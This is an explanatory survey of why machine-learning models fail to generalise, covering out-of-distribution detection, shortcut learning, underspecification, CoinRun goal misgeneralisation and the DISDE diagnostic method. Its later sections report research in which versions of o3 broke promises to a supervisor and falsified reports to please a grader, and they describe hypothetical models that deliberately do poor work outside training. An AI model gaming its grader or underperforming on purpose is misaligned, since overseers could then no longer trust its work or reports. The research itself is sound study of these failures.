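If it holds, designers can use it. Suppose a system sorts images into ten equally common classes, earning 1 point for a right answer, losing 4 for a wrong one and getting 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess scores (0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 4) = −3.5 points on average. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points for each option, and it declined more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, because declining was never the right answer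 in its training data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The mango buyer has only two inputs to compare, and can check whether the stall ever sold fruit of a given colour and softness. This check doesn't work for photographs, because almost every new photograph differs from all the old ones in some way. Researchers have therefore built out-of-distribution detectors, which score how strange each input is and flag those above a threshold. Most detectors use a classifier already trained for another purpose. Some use its confidence, such as the highest probability it gives to any class. Others use its features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a class, and measure how far they are from the typical features of each class in training.

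Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures what people want to know. Low confidence shows that the classifier assigns similar probabilities to different classes, which also happens with ordinary images that contain two things at once. Distant features show that the input is unusual in the respects that the classifier learned to represent, and training doesn't reward it for learning any that don't help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the network could separate its three classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, a detector that used its features ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

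They also tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images passed, the detectors that relied on confidence also let through an average of more than 60% of the images from elsewhere. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed can still be real, since it was an average over many images and was strongest for very unusual ones. But it can be of little use for judging a single image that is only slightly unfamiliar.

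The usual remedies helped only partly. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even with the largest, a detector given examples of the foreign images still made errors on the hardest comparison. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

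Modelling the training inputs directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and foreign ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns the same low probability to −2 and 2, although 2 is typical of foreign inputs and −2 is very rare among them. To separate the two groups well, you need some information about the foreign inputs, which you usually lack.

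Li and colleagues argue convincingly against treating these scores as a general test for foreign inputs. But some people who use detectors may instead want to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. They couldn't learn that even from a perfect detector, because a model can be right about foreign inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

### When fitting nothing works better

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that an unfitted model can predict at least as well as a fitted one. Dawes compared ordinary regression, which estimates a weight for each predictor, with a rule that puts all the predictors on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of the paper's examples. The regression figures come from cases not used to estimate the weights.

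| What the rules predicted | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of psychology graduate students | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The bias-variance decomposition explains both the wins and the loss of the equal-weight rule. Its weights aren't estimated from the sample, so it has essentially no variance and can't overfit. Its only avoidable error is bias, which stays the same however much data there is. In regression, estimating k weights from n examples adds error of roughly k/n times the irreducible error. The grades data had 90 students and ten predictors, so estimation added about 11%. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and eleven predictors, so it added only about 1.3%, and the fitted weights predicted better.

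The equal-weight rule contains knowledge, because someone had to choose the predictors and decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes also tried random weights with the right signs, and even their predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the students' grades. When the predictors tend to rise and fall together, the exact weights matter little. But if someone had chosen the predictors or their signs by searching through data from the same 90 students, the rule could still have overfitted.

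*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 methods that use past returns to set each asset's share. None of the 14 did consistently better than the equal split across seven datasets. The measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For a set of American industry sectors, the classical method of balancing return against risk had a monthly ratio of 0.38 on the data used to fit it. On later months its ratio was only 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the equal split.

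For 25 assets, the classical method must estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. DeMiguel and colleagues typically used ten years of monthly data, but they calculated that the method would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, before it could be expected to beat the equal split. With 50 assets, it would need about 500 years, and returns would have to follow the same distribution the whole time.

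## Several rules fit equally well: underspecification and shortcuts

An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. If nearly all the cows in its training photographs are in pastures, this rule works on those photographs and on held-out ones, but it fails when a cow is on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts. A shortcut does well on new data from the same source as the training data, but badly on data that differ systematically from it.

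One toy example contains only stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned the locations, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors everywhere in the picture. All three rules fitted the training pictures, so the choice between them depended on the network's design.

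The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Beery and colleagues then measured the problem with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and photograph nearly the same background every time. A classifier trained at ten sites got 19% of the animal photographs wrong on other days at the same sites, and 41% wrong at nine new sites in the same region, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%. This roughly halved the gap between the old and new sites, so the background probably caused part of it, though cropping also makes the animal easier to find.

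### Overfitting, distribution shift or a separate cause

Relying on grass lowers the error on new pasture photographs, and a larger collection of them would only reinforce the rule, so it isn't overfitting in the narrow sense. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction, classifying a rule as overfitted if it already fails on held-out data and as a shortcut if it fails only on data from elsewhere. Beery and colleagues do describe reliance on the backgrounds at the training sites as overfitting, which is reasonable in a broader sense because the backgrounds are peculiarities of the training data and don't help elsewhere.

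The term "overfitting" is easier to defend if the source is defined more broadly. Beery and colleagues picked their camera sites at random, so the source could be all the camera sites in the region. The nine new sites would then provide new data from that source, and the training sample would contain only ten sites, despite its 13,553 photographs. Under that definition, learning the ten backgrounds is overfitting in the narrow sense, and the remedy is more sites rather than more photographs from the same sites. This defence doesn't apply to the cow on the beach if the source contains only pastures.

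Distribution shift explains when the failure appears, because the error rises only once the photographs change, between the held-out and deployment figures. It doesn't explain why one model fails and another doesn't, since a classifier that recognised cows by their shape could go through the same shift without a rise in error.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that underspecification is a separate cause of poor generalisation. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different rules with equally low held-out error. These rules may behave very differently on other data, and the procedure has no basis for choosing the one that people want. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failures, in which the training data favour the misleading cue. For example,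 one classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photographs don't show, even the best possible rule for data from that source would use the ink.

An invented example shows how much the quality of the cue matters. A mango seller puts stickers on fruit that seems good, and a classifier given both softness and stickers learns to rely on the stickers alone. At the next market the stickers are random, so the classifier gets half the mangoes wrong. The table compares this sticker rule with a softness rule on held-out fruit from the original stall.

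| How the seller places stickers | Error of softness rule | Error of sticker rule | What went wrong in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By softness, with 5% mistakes | 0% | 5% | Underfitting: the classifier missed a better rule |
| By softness, without mistakes | 0% | 0% | Underspecification: both rules fit equally well |
| By softness and smell | 4% | 1% | Nothing: stickers were the better guide at this stall |

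The type of shift also differs between the rows. If the seller makes mistakes, the stall has some good mangoes without stickers and the new market has more of them, which is covariate shift inside the support. If the seller makes no mistakes, the stall never has a good mango without a sticker, so those at the new market fall outside the support. If the seller also smells the fruit, a sticker at the stall carries information that it doesn't carry at the new market, which is concept shift.

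Underspecification should therefore have its own name, but it covers only some shortcuts. It leads to failure only in combination with distribution shift, when several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new cases. More data from the same source would not help, and neither would a simpler or more flexible model.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

One of the simplest examples in D’Amour and colleagues has no misleading cue at all. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the number of days for which people stay infectious on average. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of

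> β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, β might be 1.1 and D one day, or β might be 0.15 and D 20 days. Both settings fit the early counts, but under the standard equations the share of the population infected at the peak is 0.4% for the first and 30% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. Data on how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between the settings.

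They looked for the same problem in neural networks by training copies that differed only in small, arbitrary ways, mainly the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. Then they ran stress tests, which check a model on deliberately altered or unusual inputs. Some used artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

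| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of 50 if the accuracies follow a bell curve. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting which copies would do best on pixelated ones.

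However, the variation between copies is small compared with the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and all 50 copies shared most of that loss. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between copies as the sign of underspecification, and by that criterion most of the drop has some other cause. But the criterion can miss cases, and they describe their method as conservative. Copies with the same design share an inductive bias, so they might all learn the same shortcut even when another rule fits the data just as well.

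The medical results are less dramatic. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the starting weights for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that this wasn't just because there were fewer such images (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. For a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. Much of this variation could be noise, and D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

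Language models varied more. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then trained 20 copies of each version to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models produced ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for a shortcut, the researchers checked whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor walking as more similar to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking". Across professions, the correlation between the difference in the two scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. The models were about equally good at rating similarity, but relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

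Even linear models can have this problem. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice of these variants. All did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more for people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

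### Predicting which networks will transfer

A network's internal representations might show how well it will do on other data when held-out accuracy doesn't. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay and seed. Every network had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise images from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes.

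The best predictors were measures of the shape of the features. The images of one class form a cloud of points in feature space, and "effective dimension" measures roughly how many directions the cloud spreads in, giving more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. Networks with higher-dimensional clouds did better on the new classes. Across five designs, Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 for effective dimension, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another good predictor was a related measure, "utility", which is low when a network has squeezed its clouds together inefficiently.

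They interpret low values as overspecialisation, where the network relies on a small set of features that are enough to separate its own ten classes. This fits with the earlier network, which learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

They also applied the measures to pairs of networks from a public repository, with the same design but different weights within each pair. The network with the higher dimension and utility did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) on new image collections, while the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better in 37%. The two results are linked because the measures were nearly always higher for the network with the lower ImageNet accuracy, so one method tended to be right where the other was wrong.

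The study is weaker evidence of underspecification than the random-seed experiments because its networks differed in their training settings and, by up to seven percentage points, in test accuracy. The new task also had new classes and a newly trained classifier, so it tested how reusable the features were rather than whether the old rule still worked. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes and damaged the images instead, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of how well a network did on the damaged images.

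### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The 100,000 training levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so the rules "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

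Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent can no longer do anything useful. One example, from slides on their work, is a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

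The overall success rate doesn't show which rule the agent learned. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps. The small advantage may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the far wall.

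Scoring skill and goal separately avoids this confusion. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper on maze games with similar ambiguities, also reports the agents' reward on levels where the intended and unintended goals coincide, and how well they achieve the unintended goal on levels where the two differ. An agent that scores well on both measures but earns little of the intended reward on the levels where the goals differ has kept its skills and is using them for the wrong goal.

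Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that the training reward left open which rule the agent would learn. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape. In another experiment, the researchers examined two parts of the CoinRun agent: the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The two parts had learned different rules from the same levels, and neither rule involved the coin.

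A little variety in training can be enough to distinguish the rules. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere. The maze required more variety. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained with its target, a piece of cheese, in a region near one corner continued to use location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

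Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's proprietary method, supplied the missing information differently. Their method used unlabelled levels with randomly placed coins to produce two candidate goals, and the only human input was a single choice between them. After further practice on such levels, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, though some of the gain may come from the practice itself.

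### Language models and reward-seeking

Small experiments with language models show a similar ambiguity. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on text in which particular tokens tended to play particular roles. If each token always has the same role, a model can memorise the pairings instead of learning the general rule. Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the test reversed the pairings. Models with a larger vocabulary passed, even though the pairings in their training data were just as consistent. Perhaps the general rule is easier to learn than the pairings when there are many tokens.

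A more worrying ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning when a program called the grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both tendencies produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

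To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues varied what they taught the models about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that gave it an incentive to break the promise.

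| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As the run went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

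The method has weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it was less successful with a model trained to please users. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of their four main coding tests and uncertain on the others. After training on either set of documents, the early version broke its promise much less often, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. Still, the difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain if the late version was simply following its developers' wishes.

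Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. In CoinRun, developers can add a few levels with the coin elsewhere, so that going right and getting the coin earn different rewards. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in every training environment, including any that developers add to catch it. More varied training may therefore fail to separate reward-seeking from the intended behaviour.

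### Passive and active failures

The CoinRun agent runs to the right in both training and testing, and its behaviour doesn't depend on detecting the difference. Some AI safety researchers call such failures passive, as opposed to active failures, in which a model detects that a case is unlike its training and performs worse because of that. For example, a model might do careful work on anything that resembles a training task and deliberately poor work on other tasks. The definition doesn't require conscious intentions, only some internal process that makes the model's output worse.

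Adding the new cases to the training data, the usual remedy, might not fix an active failure. The model might learn only that these cases are now part of training, and improve on them while still doing badly on other cases outside the training data.

Error rates can't distinguish the two kinds of failure, because both produce good results on held-out data and bad ones in use. A better test would interfere with the part of the network that recognises training tasks. If the model then did better on unfamiliar tasks, it must already have had the necessary ability, which would point to an active failure.

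There is evidence that models can recognise when they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and Anthropic's model wrote nothing about it. In one transcript from their own experiment, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership wanted honesty. It then reasoned that the task's automatic tests would fail an honest answer, concluded that the setting couldn't be one that rewarded honesty, and broke its promise. They chose this transcript because it was striking, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reasoning is.

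These findings don't demonstrate an active failure, because the experiment changed what the models believed the grader would reward, not whether they believed they were still in training. The models also got these beliefs from invented documents, and the versions of o3 used had no safety training, so the results don't show how often released models would behave this way.

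## How to tell the causes apart

Most of the causes described so far produce different patterns of error, so a series of checks can narrow them down. The list starts with the check that takes the least effort, and each later check relies on the results of the earlier ones.

1. Check the measurement. If the labels and test data are sound, the errors are real.
2. Compare training error with the lowest achievable error. If they are close, the model isn't underfitting, at least on average.
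3. Compare held-out error with training error. If they are close, overfitting explains little.
4. Compare deployment error with held-out error. If they are close, distribution shift is probably not the main problem.
5. Split the deployment cases by whether similar inputs occurred in training. If the model does well on the familiar ones, their relation to the outcome probably hasn't changed.
6. Refit the model on deployment data. If the error falls sharply, the new cases weren't simply too hard.
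7. Retrain with other random seeds. If the copies do equally well on held-out data but very differently in deployment, the training data didn't settle those predictions.

### Wrong labels and unavoidable errors

A wrong label can turn a correct prediction into an apparent error. Suppose classifier D, which learned from stall fruit and now works at the harbour, really gets only 4% of harbour mangoes wrong, but the inspector who labels them is wrong about one in six. If the two make their mistakes independently, D's measured error is

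> (0.04 × 5/6) + (0.96 × 1/6) = 19%

In that case, more than four in five of D's apparent errors are actually the inspector's mistakes. Tasting a few dozen of the disputed mangoes again would reveal this and cost far less than a new training set.

The held-out cases also need checking, because they may overlap with the training cases or have been used to choose the model. Schmidt (2025) explains in *Testing for Overfitting* that adjusting a model's settings to lower its held-out error is mathematically much like training on the held-out cases. The final measurement therefore needs cases that were not used to choose the model.

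Once the measurements are sound, you still need to know what error is achievable to interpret the training error. Ng gives the made-up example of a speech recogniser that gets 15% of its training clips wrong and 30% of new ones. If people can understand every clip, about 15 points of the training error are avoidable and a larger model may help. If 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand, only one point is avoidable, and the main problem is the 15-point gap between training clips and new ones. Ng suggests listening to about 100 training clips that the model got wrong and noting what was difficult about each and whether a person could transcribe it.

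Classifier B fails this check because it misclassifies 19% of its training fruit, while C and D misclassify only 4% of fresh fruit from the same stall. Training errors of 1% to 3% rule out serious underfitting on average for A, C and D, though they could still do badly on a rare variety. A very low training error is only a reason to look closely at the held-out error. Ng treats a training error below the achievable minimum as a sign of overfitting, but the vote of 101 neighbours memorised every wrong label and still predicted as well as possible.

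### Ng's training-dev set

A's held-out error is 19 points above its training error. C and D show that at least 16 of A's 20 points of held-out error were avoidable, so irreducible error can't account for most of the gap and A has overfitted.

With few held-out cases, a gap can be due to chance. Schmidt gives a test for this. If a model's true error on new cases is within ε/2 of its training error, the probability that its measured held-out error on m cases differs from the training error by more than ε is at most

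> 2 × exp(−ε²m/2)

With 1,000 held-out cases, this probability falls below 5% once the gap exceeds 8.6 points. A's gap is well above that threshold, while the other three have gaps of only one point. The test is conservative and could miss a small real gap. Schmidt also notes that the test may detect distribution shift instead of overfitting if the test cases come from a different source.

Ng's training-dev set ("dev" is short for "development") prevents that confusion. In Ng's example, a team trains a cat detector mainly on pictures from the internet, but its users will submit photographs from their phones. The team finds an error of 10% on phone photographs, compared with 1% on the training pictures. The gap could come from overfitting or distribution shift, because the phone photographs are both new to the model and from a different source. Ng therefore keeps some pictures from the training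 source out of training. The error on this training-dev set is the held-out error, and the error on phone photographs is the deployment error.

| Training error | Training-dev error | Error on phone photographs | Ng's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | High variance, or overfitting |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | High avoidable bias, or underfitting |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Data mismatch |

These diagnoses assume that people make almost no errors on the task. In the last row, 8.5 points of the 9-point gap between training and phone photographs appear only when the source changes, so more internet pictures would probably help little.

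A mismatch can also hide overfitting on a small group. Ng describes a speech recogniser that fails mostly on recordings made in cars, which are rare in its training data. If it does well on the car recordings it trained on but badly on those in the training-dev set, it hasn't learned to handle car noise in general, and more car recordings should help.

### Separating C from D

C and D have the same three errors, with a 16-point rise from held-out to deployment error. The buyer can tell them apart by comparing each new mango with the training mango closest to it in colour and softness. The figures in this table are invented, like those in the original one.

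| Check | C: stall with a new variety | D: harbour warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new fruit that resembles training fruit | 90% | 20% |
| Error on that fruit | 21% | 4% |
| Error on the remaining fruit | 11% | 24% |
| Overall deployment error | 20% | 20% |
| Error on fresh deployment fruit after refitting | 4% | 5% |
| Range of deployment errors across ten seeds | 19–21% | 12–31% |

D does as well on familiar-looking fruit at the harbour as it did at the stall, so its extra errors come from fruit unlike any it trained on. C fails on fruit that looks familiar. This could be because the relation between look and taste has changed, because borderline fruit has become more common, or both. To separate the two causes, the buyer can take held-out fruit from before the change and weight it to match the mix of looks among the familiar fruit now on sale. If C gets 5% of this reweighted fruit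 wrong, the harder mix accounts for one point of the 17-point rise from 4% to 21%, and the changed relation accounts for the other 16.

After refitting, both classifiers do nearly as well on the new fruit as they originally did at the stall, so the new fruit isn't much harder to judge. If the error had stayed near 20%, the buyer might have needed another input, such as smell. But a refitted model can also do badly because it had too few new cases to learn from. Ng suggests two checks that take less effort: asking people to judge the deployment cases, and adding a small share of those cases to the training data.

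Machine fault diagnosis gives a real example of refitting. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to recognise motor faults from vibration and sound under three operating conditions, then tested them under a fourth. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 69.9%, and only 42.3% for the hardest condition. Networks trained on the target condition itself reached at least 99.8%, whichever condition was the target. The recordings therefore contained almost everything needed to identify the faults, and the low accuracy came from training under other conditions.

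In the mango example, ten copies of D trained with different seeds give widely different answers at the harbour, so the stall's fruit didn't determine those answers. The copies of C agree because the old data determined their answers, which are now wrong. Even if the copies of D had agreed, the stall's fruit might still not have determined their answers, since copies with the same design can all extend a rule in the same wrong way. The spread across seeds matters more here than the average. Dong and colleagues also retrained their chosen models with extra seeds, but they averaged the results to make their comparison of methods less noisy.

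### DISDE

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) turns the comparison of familiar inputs into a general method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). The method needs labelled cases from both the training source and the target source. The training-source cases must be held out from training so that overfitting doesn't distort the comparison.

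The method first trains a second classifier, which sees only the inputs and estimates which source each case came from. Inputs that it can't place confidently are common to both sources. With equally large samples, each case from the training source then gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target case gets the probability that it came from the training source. A mango of a kind that only the harbour sells gets a weight near zero. After weighting, both samples have approximately the same mix of inputs, with a density proportional to

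> p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the training and target sources. This shared mix makes it possible to go from one source to the other in stages, using four average errors:

- E1: training source, with its own mix of inputs
- E2: training source, with the shared mix
- E3: target source, with the shared mix
- E4: target source, with its own mix

E2 − E1 is the rise in error from familiar but harder inputs becoming more common. E3 − E2 is the rise from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, since only the outcomes differ between those two averages. E4 − E3 is the rise from inputs that are common in the target source but rare or absent in training. The three differences add up to the total rise in error, E4 − E1.

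Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. In one case study, they trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had a job, but left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics were not equally likely to have a job in the two states. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. In a second study, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and in a third it contained too many of them. The target in both was the general population. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

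| Shift | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 |

The changed relation accounts for about three-quarters of the loss in Maryland, with a standard error of about one point. Cai and colleagues repaired this concept shift by adding the variable behind it, education, to the model. When they retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

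The age studies needed other fixes. When the training data contained nobody over 25, adding people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were included but too rare, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%. Yet DISDE attributed most of the loss in that second study to rare or unseen inputs, which could have led someone to pay for a new survey. Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. In these tests, DISDE was more reliable at separating changed inputs from a changed relation.

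Liu and colleagues used the same method on the income model that lost accuracy when moved from California to Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between the inputs and income changed. Adding the census answer on how well people speak English cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) automates part of this search by looking for the smallest set of inputs whose role in the model has to change to recover the lost performance.

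### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Likely to help | Likely to waste effort or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | A more flexible model, longer training, better inputs, weaker regularisation | More data from the same source, stronger regularisation |
| Overfitting | More data from the same source, stronger regularisation, averaging several models | Weaker regularisation |
| Familiar but harder inputs more common | Reweighting if the model fits them badly, better inputs if every model does | More data in the old proportions |
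| Changed relation | Newly labelled cases, recording the variable behind the change | More old data, reweighting by inputs |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Labelled cases of the new kind, declining to answer | More old data |
| Underspecification | Cases on which the competing rules disagree | Choosing between the rules by held-out error |

Regularising an underfitted model can increase its error, as the straight line fitted to y = x² shows. The line's mean squared error over the training range is 0.0056. A penalty that halves its slope raises the error to 0.026, nearly five times as much, whereas adding an x² term would remove the error. More data wouldn't help either, because even the best possible line has an error of 0.0056. Ng recommends plotting held-out error against the number of training examples. If the curve has flattened out above the error you need, doubling the data could take months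 and barely reduce the error.

Under concept shift, extra data from the old source can hold back learning from the new one. Suppose 20% of green mangoes used to be good, and 70% are now. A classifier pools old and new green mangoes and predicts whichever label is more common. With 1,000 old ones, it calls green mangoes bad until the buyer has collected more than 1,500 new ones. With 2,000 old ones, the buyer needs more than 3,000. Until then, the classifier is wrong about 70% of new green mangoes. A classifier trained on only 50 new green mangoes would almost certainly call them good and be wrong about 30%.

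Ng makes the same point with house prices. A house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit, so adding Detroit sales to the training data makes predictions for New York worse if size is the only input. Either leaving out the Detroit sales or adding the city as an input solves the problem. Cat pictures from the internet and from phones don't conflict in this way, because the same rule can classify both correctly, so a sufficiently large network can usually learn from the two together without harm.

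A remedy for distribution shift can also cause overfitting. A team that lacks car recordings might add car noise to 1,000 hours of clean speech. If the team repeats a single hour of noise throughout, the result may sound fine to a person, but Ng warns that the model may overfit to that hour and fail in other cars.

### Methods built for distribution shift

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to withstand distribution shift. They usually compare these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the available data and minimises the average error. WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, became a standard benchmark for these methods. Cai and colleagues report that in a study by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary models did much worse on the shifted WILDS data than on unshifted data, and the special methods brought no meaningful improvement.

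Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why one such method, DANN, failed on satellite photographs. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. DANN uses unlabelled target images to learn features that look alike in both sources. This reduced the drop in performance from changed inputs to 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 under ordinary training. But the drop from a changed relation between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop was almost as large as with ordinary training. Forcing the two sources to look alike can remove differences that matter for classifying the images.

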